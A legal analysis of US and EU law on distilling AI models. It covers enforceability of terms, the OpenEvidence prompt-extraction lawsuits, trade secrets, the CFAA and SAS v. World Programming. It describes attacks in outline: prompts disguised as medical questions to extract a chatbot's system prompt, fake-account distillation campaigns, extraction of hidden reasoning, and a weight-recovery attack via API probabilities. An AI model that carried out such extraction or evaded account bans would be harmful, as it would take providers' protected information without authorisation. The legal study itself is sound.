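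Courts usually ask whether a claim involves something beyond copying that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about whether a customer's promise is enough. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that banned commercial use of the database it came with. The court reasoned that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many other courts have followed it.

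The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of breaching its terms by displaying copied transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. The court dismissed the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law governs.

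Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation, since an AI company also uses its terms to control text it doesn't own. The comparison is strong but imperfect, because Google displayed the transcriptions themselves, whereas a distiller trains on the answers and may never publish them. A provider could argue that its terms ban using the answers for a particular purpose, building a rival, rather than copying them. Henderson and Lemley accept a similar argument for terms that ban using a model to impersonate people or spread disinformation. They think those terms have a better chance in court because they protect the public, while a ban on rivals mainly protects the provider.

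A second kind of preemption applies when a state-law claim would obstruct the aims of federal law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that collected and sold public posts. Judge Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that X's contract claim would create a private copyright system competing with the one Congress enacted. X could stop others from copying posts that belonged to its users, block fair use, which lets people use copyrighted work without permission for some purposes, and restrict the use of material that nobody can own, such as usernames.

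Alsup distinguished X's standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. A large business that negotiated its agreement with an AI provider would therefore have a weaker defence than someone who clicked "I agree". The ruling came from a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

OpenAI has made this issue harder for itself, because its terms for individuals apply California law and send court cases to San Francisco, where Alsup made the ruling. Henderson and Lemley list the appeals court for that region among those that may reject the *ProCD* approach. They also note that California refuses as a matter of public policy to enforce agreements not to compete, although its courts are more lenient about deals between businesses than about limits on employees.

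### What a provider could win

Legal Layer objects that a provider can hold customers to a promise without owning the answers. It relies on *ProCD* and on *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), in which another federal appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering over one judge's dissent. Even Henderson and Lemley say that some terms may prove enforceable against people who actually accepted them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. A distiller with an API account would have trouble denying that it accepted the terms. Someone who used a public page without logging in, as was possible with ChatGPT in October 2024, could deny it more plausibly. Meta lost a claim of this kind in 2024 because the company it sued had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without needing an account.

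The provider would then have to prove its losses, which Henderson and Lemley expect to be hard. If Anthropic sued Alibaba, for example, it would have to show how many customers it had lost because of the copying, and it couldn't establish that from a count of exchanges.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement also caps most claims at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer had paid $60,000, OpenAI could recover at most that amount for an honest misreading of the ban. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so it would probably not protect someone who deliberately and secretly distilled a model.

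Other legal routes have problems too. Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to override most unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims that rest on copying. California courts generally require damage to a company's servers before they treat scraping as trespass. Trade secret and computer-access law raise separate questions about how the distiller got the answers.

### Why providers have rarely gone to court

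When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no AI developer had sued to enforce its terms, either for damages or for an injunction (a court order to stop). They found only lesser measures, such as account suspensions. Meta had also sent copyright notices to websites hosting leaked copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread.

By July 2026, no major court case had tested these terms. The closest decided case Legal Layer cited was a dispute over insurance quotes. Sokhansanj mentioned one suit over extracting hidden information from a model, but the parties settled before a ruling on the merits. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the 2026 campaigns with account bans, public reports and appeals to Congress.

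Court records may not show every dispute. OpenAI's contracts require arbitration for most claims, which is usually private, though they let OpenAI ask a court for an injunction against misuse. Suing a Chinese company over accounts opened under false names would also be difficult, regardless of the contract's terms.

Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason for restraint. AI companies train their own models on text from websites, many of which now forbid this in their terms. A company that persuaded a court to enforce its ban on distillation would help those websites sue it. If it lost, other providers would also find their bans harder to enforce.

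The terms influence people even without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on ChatGPT's answers, which Google denied. They also cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts a court would not enforce.

Closing an account is the easiest sanction to impose. OpenAI can suspend or delete an account if it determines that the user broke the rules, and its own support team handles appeals. Losing an account can be a severe penalty for a researcher whose project depends on one model, but it matters much less to a proxy network that replaces banned accounts. The terms therefore restrict law-abiding users most, which is one of Henderson and Lemley's main objections to relying on them.

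A provider would have a much better case if it could show fraud. Someone who opens accounts under false names or gets around a ban has done something wrong regardless of who owns the answers. Legal Layer argues that concealment also makes it harder to describe the activity as honest study of a product. Henderson and Lemley, despite their doubts about the terms, agree that a provider has better-established claims against people who bypass its login system. If Anthropic could prove its allegations about fake accounts, it would not have to rely only on the contract's ban on competing models.

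### People who never accepted the terms

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT 10,000 programming questions for her own work and posts the conversations online. Ben, who has never had an OpenAI account, downloads them and uses them to train a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Ben hasn't breached OpenAI's terms, because he never agreed to them.

Ana probably hasn't broken one either. OpenAI's terms give her ownership of the answers, and she didn't use them to develop a model. Her position would be worse if she had collected the answers for Ben. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic forbids its customers to "support any third party's attempt" to build a competing product from its service. OpenAI's terms for individuals ban helping anyone to reverse engineer its models, but their ban on training rival models doesn't mention helping others.

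Ben might not be in breach even if he had an account. OpenAI's services agreement defines "Output" as the answers to a customer's own inputs, and states that answers generated for other users are not that customer's output. The ban on competing models covers only "Output" in this sense. On a literal reading, a business with an OpenAI account could train a competing model on Ana's conversations without breaching the clause, though OpenAI would presumably dispute this.

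This gap matters because many model answers are already in circulation, including the posted conversations behind the 2023 imitation models and the web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data. Henderson and Lemley add that people paid to write training data sometimes paste in a model's answers without telling anyone. A developer can therefore train on another company's outputs without meaning to.

If Ana gives the text to Ben, a copyright in it could restrict what he does with it, but Ana's contract with OpenAI normally can't. Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to a physical object or a copy of a program against later owners. Henderson and Lemley see nothing comparable here, because OpenAI gives Ana the text without attaching terms that would bind later recipients.

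Legal Layer is more cautious and warns that someone who builds on an open-weight model inherits earlier breaches of licence. Its example is a model trained on Llama 3 outputs in mid-2024, when Meta still banned this. The warning goes too far as a claim about contracts, because the later developer may never have accepted Meta's licence for Llama 3. It makes more sense for trade secrets, where people can be liable if they knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained a secret improperly. Legal Layer says this would be very hard to prove against a developer who trained on a public dataset.

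If SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic alleges, it faces more legal risk than Ben. A vendor that collected the transcripts to sell to SenseTime may have breached Anthropic's ban on helping competitors, and SenseTime's knowledge of the arrangement could matter. Even so, the most obvious contract claim would be against the vendor, which may have little money, rather than against SenseTime.

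### Whether rivals should be free to learn from outputs

A court might refuse to enforce the bans even if it could. Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when a company serves people only on condition that they don't compete with it. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a computer program because the owner's licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. The doctrine behind that ruling would not apply directly to AI outputs if they have no copyright, but Henderson and Lemley see the same danger in the providers' terms. States that allow agreements not to compete usually require limits on how long they last and where they apply, and the AI clauses have neither limit.

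Vincent, a computer scientist, pointed out in January 2025 that AI companies were defending their right to train on almost anything while denying competitors the right to train on their models' outputs. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a company can believe both that copyright law permits training on public text and that customers should keep to the terms they accepted. But many of the websites that supplied the text also had terms, and AI companies are accused of ignoring them.

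Sokhansanj makes a broader version of this argument. Frontier models draw on open-source software, published research and the writing of millions of people. If their developers could learn from everyone else but stop others from learning from them, a few companies with large amounts of computing power and user data would become even harder to challenge.

The argument for the ban is that copying lets rivals benefit from work they didn't pay for. Suppose a developer spends $100 million teaching a model a new skill, and a rival can get most of that skill by spending $5 million on answers and training. The rival can charge less because it has less to recover. If the first developer expects this, it may decide not to spend the $100 million, and then neither company has the skill. The rival did pay for the answers, but the price was set for customers who aren't using them to build a competing model.

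Patents and copyrights exist to solve a similar problem, so it would be odd to dismiss the argument just because AI companies make it. How much the argument justifies depends on figures that nobody has published. If distillation saves a strong competitor only a few months, the first developer still has time to profit from its lead. Leading developers have kept investing heavily while rivals distilled their models, which suggests that distillation has not yet removed the incentive to invest.

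Musk's evidence in the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that distilling competitors' models is common. Sokhansanj reports that Musk said AI companies generally distil one another's models and acknowledged that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's. xAI now forbids its customers to use its outputs this way. Musk was OpenAI's opponent in the case and had reason to make xAI's conduct sound normal, but his admission about xAI was against his own company's interest.

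The testimony makes it harder for any American AI company to ask a court for sympathy, but it doesn't make the practice lawful. If xAI obtained the outputs through an account, the admission could even help OpenAI prove a breach of contract.

A narrower clause could partly address both sides' concerns. For example, a provider could ban training a competing model on outputs for the first year after a release, but exempt small classifiers and published research. That would protect much of the provider's head start without permanently barring others from learning from the model. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures set such limits than leave them to the companies. A bill in Congress would give some existing terms legal weight they now lack.

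## OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical: reverse engineering a model under US law

A provider that doubts a court will enforce its terms of use can also sue under laws on trade secrets, computer access and copyright. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical research, used all three in February 2025. It sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie for trying to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt.

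The case raised the question of how much a competitor may learn about a product by typing questions into it. Distillation raises the same legal problem, but this case was not about distillation, because nobody accused Pathway of training a model on OpenEvidence's answers.

### The accusation

Members of the public can ask OpenEvidence's chatbot two questions a week. Healthcare professionals get unlimited use of a more powerful version after registering with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that the US government assigns to each provider. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie registered from Montreal in September 2024 with the NPI of a real professional in Florida. On 9 November he allegedly sent dozens of prompts, many disguised as medical questions, to try to make the chatbot print its hidden instructions.

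OpenEvidence wrote to Pathway on 19 December, demanding that it stop and explain what it had obtained. OpenEvidence says that Pathway tried to gain access again after the letter and would agree only to a "voluntary pause".

In its complaint, OpenEvidence accepted that companies test each other's chatbots, and compared this to a soda maker tasting a competitor's drink. It likened Mullie's prompts to sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe. OpenEvidence asked the court to make Pathway hand over its source code and internal messages, and to order the destruction of any product derived from OpenEvidence's secrets.

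### The defence

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much smaller event, a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Mullie had used his own name and email address, and he has no NPI because he is licensed as a doctor in Canada. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's technical lead, who is not a doctor, had opened a Pathway account by posing as one.

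The two sides' positions on four of the five claims were:

| Claim | OpenEvidence's allegation | Pathway's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway acquired the system prompt or threatened to | OpenEvidence described only attempts, and never showed the court the prompt, even in confidence |
| Computer access | Mullie got in with someone else's NPI, and OpenEvidence spent over $5,000 responding | The site was open to the public, Pathway took nothing and no computer suffered damage |
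| Contract | Mullie accepted terms that banned impersonation and getting round protective measures | Visitors could use the site without agreeing to any terms, and OpenEvidence lost nothing |
| Digital locks on copyrighted work | Mullie bypassed the NPI check and the chatbot's built-in refusals | Typing a question into a public chatbot does not break a lock |

The fourth claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose exemptions matter more to researchers than to competitors. The fifth alleged unfair competition under Massachusetts law.

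Pathway's contract argument looks weak because it concerns visitors without accounts, and Mullie had registered for one. Its argument about attempts is much stronger. OpenEvidence alleged success only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects and hopes to prove later. Under the trade secret statute, a company can recover damages only if someone has acquired, disclosed or used its secret. A court can also forbid threatened misappropriation, which probably explains why OpenEvidence used the word "threatened" so often in its complaint. If the chatbot's answers revealed no secrets, such an order was the most OpenEvidence could realistically expect from this claim.

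### How the lawsuits ended

The Pathway case ended without a ruling or a settlement of its own. In August 2025 Doximity, a telehealth company, announced that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit on 23 October. The withdrawal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could sue again, and it planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit it had filed against Doximity in June.

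In that suit, OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors to manipulate its chatbot, according to Legal.io's *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Doximity replied that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", as quoted in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). In a third suit, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of getting information from OpenEvidence's product by breaking its terms. OpenEvidence's lawyers told the court in a letter filed on 31 October 2025 that the two companies had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

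The Doximity case went furthest. On 22 January 2026 the court dismissed OpenEvidence's claim for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) but let its other claims proceed, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Doximity's financial disclosures. Most of the counterclaims against OpenEvidence also survived. The surviving claims could therefore succeed if the alleged facts were true, but the companies settled in October 2026 before anyone tested those facts, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

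The three suits therefore ended without a final ruling on whether a system prompt is a trade secret, whether extracting one with prompts is improper, or whether using another person's NPI made the access illegal.

### When reverse engineering becomes improper

Lawyers and law professors found the trade secret claim the most interesting part of the Pathway case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

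Someone who acquires a trade secret breaks the law only by using improper means. The statute lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage as examples, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. The exclusion reflects an older rule. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court treated it as fair and honest to work backwards from a known product to find out how it was made.

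Coca-Cola's formula is the standard example of a trade secret. A chapter by lawyers at the firm Weil in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes how a YouTuber called LabCoatz produced a "chemically identical" drink early in 2026, after a year of work with borrowed laboratory equipment. LabCoatz worked from the drink itself, whereas bribing an employee for the formula would have been illegal even if it produced the same recipe.

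Extracting a system prompt is harder to classify. Mullie entered the prompts in the same box that doctors use for their questions, and if they had worked, OpenEvidence's own product would have displayed the secret. That is very different from breaking into a factory. It isn't quite like analysing a drink either, because the prompts were meant to trick the chatbot into ignoring its owner's restrictions. According to Chambers, a court might regard such prompts as improper, especially if they break the site's terms, or it might see them as a new form of reverse engineering.

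The owner of a system prompt also has a problem whether or not its chatbot reveals the prompt. If the chatbot refuses, as Pathway says OpenEvidence's did, the competitor has acquired nothing. If the chatbot reveals the prompt after a few simple tricks, the competitor can argue that anyone could readily have discovered it and that the owner did not take reasonable steps to protect it. OpenEvidence could point to encryption, training against such tricks, confidentiality agreements and the small number of employees who knew the prompt. Pathway replied that some leading AI companies, such as Anthropic, publish their system prompts.

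### A broken promise or a false name

Most distillers have accepted terms that forbid distillation. Whether breaking those terms makes the acquisition improper depends on how broadly a court reads "breach of a duty to maintain secrecy".

A customer who promises not to train a competing model has not promised to keep anything secret. OpenAI's customers own the answers they receive and can publish them. A distiller who posted a million answers online might break other terms, but it is hard to see what secret those answers would contain. A ban on extracting the system prompt is closer to the statute's wording because it concerns something the provider hides. But a customer who accepts that ban still promises not to look for the secret, which is different from promising to keep it.

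Legal Layer disagrees, arguing that knowingly breaking an accepted ban on distillation is enough to lose the protection for reverse engineering. It relies on *ProCD* and *Bowers*, but the courts in those cases only enforced contracts. Neither case shows that someone who breaks a contract also misappropriates a trade secret. Legal Layer partly concedes this, accepting that where the access was honest, a court could find only a breach of contract, and that the breach would then serve mainly as evidence against a defence of reverse engineering.

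Using a false identity is legally riskier because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, but the person must still have obtained a secret through the lie. Pathway argued that Mullie could have typed the same prompts into the public version. That argument is only partly convincing, because the public version allowed two questions a week, so 24 prompts would have taken him 12 weeks, and it ran on a model trained with less data. The false number got him unlimited questions and the better product, although by Pathway's account it didn't get him the secret.

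The same distinction applies to the distillation campaigns. If an operator in China opens 1,000 accounts under invented names, it obtains Claude's answers by misrepresentation, but an honest customer elsewhere can buy the same kind of answers. Sokhansanj considers this the main obstacle to a trade secret claim, since it is hard to call information secret when a company sells it to anyone with an account.

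### Can millions of public answers add up to a secret?

The best precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife ran a website that gave anyone free life insurance quotes. A competitor used software to collect tens of millions of quotes and rebuild the database that produced them. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that the collection could be a trade secret even though every quote in it was public. In 2024, it upheld a lower court's later finding that the competitor was liable for the scraping.

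The decision makes sense because the website gave customers individual quotes, and nobody using it normally could have obtained the whole database. A person who requested a quote every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 38 years to collect 40 million. The court drew on *E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant and photographed its layout. The flight was legal, but an appeals court still considered it an improper way to learn the secret because the company could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over a building site.

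The millions of exchanges through fake accounts that Anthropic has reported differ from the scraping of Compulife's database in what the collector ends up with. Each quote scraped from Compulife was a piece of an existing database. A model generates its answers only when the distiller asks for them, and together those answers don't make up any file on the provider's computers.

Legal Layer argues that *Compulife* points towards liability, but acknowledges that extending the case to distillation is untested. It suggests that the secret is the model's learned behaviour, including the weights. However, distillation doesn't recover the weights. R1's students are far smaller than R1, so they can't contain a copy of its weights. A student does learn some of the teacher's behaviour, but Legal Layer also says that no court protects a competitor's general ability to be good at something. A provider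 would have to identify something more specific than skill at programming and show that the student had acquired it.

*Compulife* fits the attack by Carlini and colleagues better. They combined probabilities from OpenAI's API, each harmless on its own, to calculate an actual matrix of the model's weights, which OpenAI kept private. This resembles rebuilding the insurance database, but it is also a very clear example of reverse engineering, so a court would have to decide which comparison mattered more. The team had OpenAI's permission, and the question never arose. The layer they recovered is nearly useless to a competitor, whereas distillation can produce a working product but fits the precedent badly.

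A provider's strongest trade secret claim may be over its model's hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the analysis would change if distillers obtained full private reasoning or token probabilities, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, OpenAI reported that operators had extracted reasoning it hides from customers, and Anthropic described similar tactics against Claude. If those reports are accurate, Sokhansanj's exception now applies to at least part of the activity. Providers encrypt the reasoning and distillers want it for training, so the text is guarded and valuable. A court would still have to decide whether text that a model writes in response to a customer's question can be the provider's trade secret.

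### Breaking a rule and getting past a gate

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000. Four rulings show roughly how the law applies to someone who distills or tests a model.

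In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, although his department's rules banned such searches. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose didn't matter under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a prohibited model on the service's answers breaks a rule about use, but doesn't enter any part of the computer that is off limits.

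In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had continued to collect public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reasoned that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably does not apply to pages anyone can open, because they have no access restriction to bypass. Despite this ruling, hiQ later agreed to a judgment against it for breach of contract.

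Pathway relied on *hiQ* because OpenEvidence let people ask questions without logging in. That argument would protect someone who had used only the public version, but it is much weaker for someone who registered as a healthcare professional, because the NPI check restricted access, though not very strongly.

*United States v. Cuomo* involved a state website that anyone could visit but that showed protected records only after a visitor entered identifying details. The defendants got the records by entering other people's details. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions under the Act, even though the site's address was public, because they had got past the check that guarded the information.

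*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) falls between these cases. Pathway quoted it for the principle that breaking a website's terms is not enough on its own to violate the Act. The result was less helpful to Pathway, because Power Ventures lost for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had sent it a letter and blocked its internet addresses.

Applied to AI models, the rulings suggest something like this:

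| What the person does | Closest ruling | Risk under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a public chatbot questions without logging in | *hiQ* | Low |
| Uses an honest account and trains a forbidden model on the answers | *Van Buren* | Low |
| Opens an account in a new name after a ban | *Power Ventures* | Substantial |
| Passes an identity check with another person's credentials | *Cuomo* | High |

Mullie's alleged conduct is closest to the last row, but the defendants in *Cuomo* obtained other people's protected records. The Florida number gave Mullie access to a service that is free to doctors, and he was a doctor, though not an American one. Chambers warns that if a public-facing identifier is enough to get in, defendants will argue that access was effectively open. Pathway also maintained that he obtained nothing, although a court might count the restricted version's ordinary answers as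 information.

The parties also disagreed about losses. OpenEvidence counted the money it had spent investigating and blocking the accounts. Pathway argued that the Act covers only harm to computers and data, and cited a passage in *Van Buren* that describes the law's definitions in those terms. But the Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so OpenEvidence had a fair chance of reaching the $5,000 threshold without showing that any computer had broken down.

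Sokhansanj regards the CFAA as the most promising basis for action against mass distillation, if the action targets false accounts, misrepresented credentials and other ways of evading a ban. No court has yet applied the Act to distillation. Someone who signs up under an invented name lies to the provider but, unlike someone who uses stolen credentials, does not use another person's authority to access the service. A laboratory that buys access from a reseller is further removed from the deception because the reseller opened the accounts, so a prosecutor would have to show what the laboratory knew or had arranged.

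The same law applies to researchers. After *Van Buren*, a tester who breaks a provider's rules on jailbreaking while using an honest account faces little risk under the CFAA. The risk rises sharply if the provider bans the tester and they open another account to finish the study, even if the research is just as valuable.

### What *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* means for distillers

OpenEvidence's complaint lists the chatbot's answers among the company's copyrighted works. That claim would be hard to defend because US law grants copyright only to human authors. The claim to the system prompt would be stronger, assuming OpenEvidence's employees wrote it. Even so, copyright protects wording and not ideas, so it could stop Pathway from pasting the prompt into its own product, but not from learning how OpenEvidence instructs its model and writing new instructions based on the same ideas.

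Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a better-known copyright case, is sometimes cited against distillation. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross wanted to build a competing tool, and when Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, it bought training material from a contractor whose lawyers had used the headnotes to write legal questions with answers. In February 2025, Judge Bibas, sitting in the federal court in Delaware, found that Ross had infringed copyright. He rejected its fair use defence because Ross had used the headnotes to build a product that would compete with Westlaw.

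The Third Circuit ruled against Ross in 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected parties in pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

The facts of *Ross* look a lot like distillation. A company that couldn't get permission used a go-between to turn a competitor's product into question-and-answer pairs, then trained a rival system on them. The legal position is different because people wrote the headnotes. Fair use is a defence to copying a protected work. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, copying them isn't infringement, so the distiller's wish to compete doesn't matter to copyright law. *Ross* therefore can't give Anthropic or OpenAI a new claim over their models' raw answers.

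The decision could still affect a company that distills a model whose outputs repeat other people's writing. OpenEvidence has a content partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If its chatbot quoted long passages from the journal and a competitor trained on those replies, the journal's publisher could sue the competitor over its own text and cite *Ross*. OpenEvidence could sue over those passages only if its agreement gave it that right.

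AI companies have another reason to be careful about relying on *Ross*. They defend their own training on books and websites as fair use, and in 2025 trial judges accepted much of that argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. A provider that asked a court to extend *Ross* to language models would be strengthening a precedent that authors and publishers could use against it.

### Whether distillation is theft

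Sokhansanj argues, mostly by elimination, that distillation isn't theft. A distiller doesn't break into the provider's computers or download the weights, so distillation could only be theft if it took some kind of intellectual property. Copyright protects the model's software, but distillation doesn't copy software. Patents don't apply because training on answers doesn't carry out the patented method, and the leading companies haven't claimed that it does. Trade secret law covers hidden information, not the ordinary answers that a company sells. That leaves breach of contract, but if every breach of a website's terms were theft, a great deal of trivial conduct would count as theft.

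Sokhansanj therefore argues that the law should focus on how distillers gain access to models. Fraud and evading bans can be illegal whatever a person does with the answers, but a new property right in the answers would also restrict people who obtained them honestly.

Legal Layer contrasts an API customer with someone who buys a drink, who owns the bottle and can analyse its contents. The API customer never owns or holds the model and gets access only on stated conditions, which Legal Layer calls "possession with strings". It argues that the law on reverse engineering was meant for people who have the product free of restrictions, and that accepting the conditions, breaking them and hiding the fact looks more like taking a secret than studying a product.

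This argument is partly right. Judges care whether someone has acted openly, and a distiller that runs thousands of disguised accounts will have trouble presenting itself as a curious customer. But the statute's exclusion for reverse engineering doesn't mention ownership, and people can learn about a product they don't own. Someone who rents a car can measure how fast it accelerates. If the rental contract forbids this, the driver has breached it, but few people would call the measurement stolen. A distiller has a stronger case than the driver because OpenAI gives its customers ownership of the answers, and the distiller uses only those.

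Sokhansanj and Legal Layer both treat fake accounts and evaded controls as the most serious legal problem. They differ over a developer who uses an honest account and pays, but trains a model that the terms forbid. Sokhansanj sees a breach of contract, while Legal Layer thinks the developer may also have misappropriated a trade secret. No court has decided whether it is misappropriation.

The answer matters because OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement limits most contract claims to a year's fees, while trade secret law has no such limit and lets a court double the damages for wilful conduct. Trade secret theft can also be a crime under the Economic Espionage Act. Sokhansanj worries that if the government starts treating distillation as trade secret theft in cases against Chinese companies, private companies will use the same definition against competitors at home.

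The statute could also apply to auditors, because its test for improper means depends on how someone acquires a secret, not on their purpose. If breaking a provider's terms were enough, a university that trained a surrogate model to check for bias, using an account opened without deception, would have acquired the provider's secret in the same way as a commercial rival. The statute also has no rule on whether a contract can prohibit reverse engineering, whereas European law has one for computer programs.

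## SAS Institute v. World Programming: the European right to study a program

Since 1991, European law has overridden contract terms that stop a program's lawful users from studying how it works. World Programming, a British company, relied on this rule after imitating SAS Institute's software without seeing the code. British courts rejected almost every claim against World Programming, but an American court awarded SAS Institute $79 million for the same conduct.

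### Matching the outputs

SAS Institute, a company in North Carolina, sells software for statistical analysis. Its customers wrote scripts in a programming language that SAS invented, so those with years of scripts couldn't easily switch to another product. World Programming saw a market for software that would run those scripts and give the same results.

Between 2003 and 2009 World Programming bought 12 copies of the SAS Learning Edition, a cheap version for students. To install it, a user had to click "Yes" to a licence that banned reverse engineering and allowed only "non-production purposes". World Programming's developers ran SAS scripts through both SAS's software and their own, and changed their own code to make the outputs more alike (*SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*, Fourth Circuit, 2017).

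Suppose a script computes the average of 4, 6 and a missing value. If SAS's program returns 5 and the new one returns 3.33, the developers can tell that SAS ignores missing values instead of counting them as zero. They can then write code that does the same. By repeating this over many scripts, they can build a program that behaves like the original, much as a distiller trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers.

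SAS sued in Britain in September 2009 and in North Carolina four months later.

### The 2012 ruling

The High Court in London referred questions of European law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012) that copyright in a program protects its code but not its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. The court reasoned that copyright in functionality would let companies monopolise ideas and would hold back technical progress. World Programming might have infringed if it had obtained part of SAS's code and used it to write something similar, but nobody had established that it had done so.

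The court then turned to the licence. The relevant law is the European Union's Software Directive, as it is usually called, and its current version is *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Article 5(3) lets a person with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study or test how it functions, to work out the ideas and principles behind it. They must do so while doing something they are entitled to do with the program, such as loading or running it. Article 8 voids any contract term that contradicts this right.

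World Programming's licence allowed it to run the Learning Edition only for non-production purposes, but the company used the software to build a commercial rival. The Court of Justice decided that, even so, the company had the right to study the program. A licensee who may run a program may also learn from running it, as long as they don't infringe its copyright.

Individual keywords and commands are not creative works, but an author can show creativity in choosing and arranging them, so copying from a manual can infringe copyright. The British courts found that World Programming had infringed the copyright in SAS's manuals, but they rejected SAS's other claims, including breach of contract. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in July 2014.

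### The same conduct in North Carolina

North Carolina law governed the licence, and it has no equivalent of Article 5(3). World Programming argued that "reverse engineer" meant recovering a program's source code, which it hadn't done. The Fourth Circuit preferred the dictionary meaning, which includes examining a product to see how it works, typically to make something similar. The licence also banned decompiling separately, so World Programming's reading would have made "reverse engineer" redundant.

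If a court read AI providers' bans on reverse engineering the same way, it could apply them to someone who had only sent prompts and studied the answers.

The jury set SAS's losses at $26,376,635. It also found that World Programming had fraudulently induced SAS to grant the licence and had broken the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. That law triples damages, which brought the award to $79,129,905.

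| Issue | British courts, applying EU law | American courts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the program's functions | No infringement | Trial judge found no infringement; appeals court set the ruling aside as moot |
| Copying from the manuals | Infringement | The parties dropped the claim |
| Breaking the licence's ban on study | Ban unenforceable | Breach of contract |
| Fraud and unfair trade practices | Not part of the case | World Programming liable |

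The European and American courts disagreed less on copyright than the outcomes suggest. According to Project DISCO, a technology policy site, the American trial judge thought SAS was trying to copyright the idea of a program that runs its language. The appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether it was right, because SAS would have gained nothing more by winning on copyright.

SAS also asked for an injunction, and both American courts refused. The damages already included future losses, and an injunction would probably have ruined World Programming, which had only one product. Its American customers would also have had to replace their software. SAS later got two other injunctions to protect its award from proceedings in Britain. The Fourth Circuit upheld them in March 2020, according to AIPLA's *SAS $79 Million Win Shielded From UK Ruling by Fourth Circuit* (2020).

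An AI provider could cite the case as proof that a ban on reverse engineering can be worth a lot of money, but would have trouble matching SAS's evidence of loss. Several SAS customers had switched to World Programming, and SAS's expert put the profits lost before trial at $13.5 million. The Fourth Circuit's opinion also doesn't address preemption, which is central to Henderson and Lemley's doubts about AI companies' terms.

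### Whether weights are a computer program

The European right applies only to computer programs, and a language model is partly ordinary software and partly a very large file of weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* finds no particular difficulty with copyright in the software, but identifies two obstacles to copyright in the weights: the weights are numbers rather than text in a programming language, and no programmer controls how they turn out.

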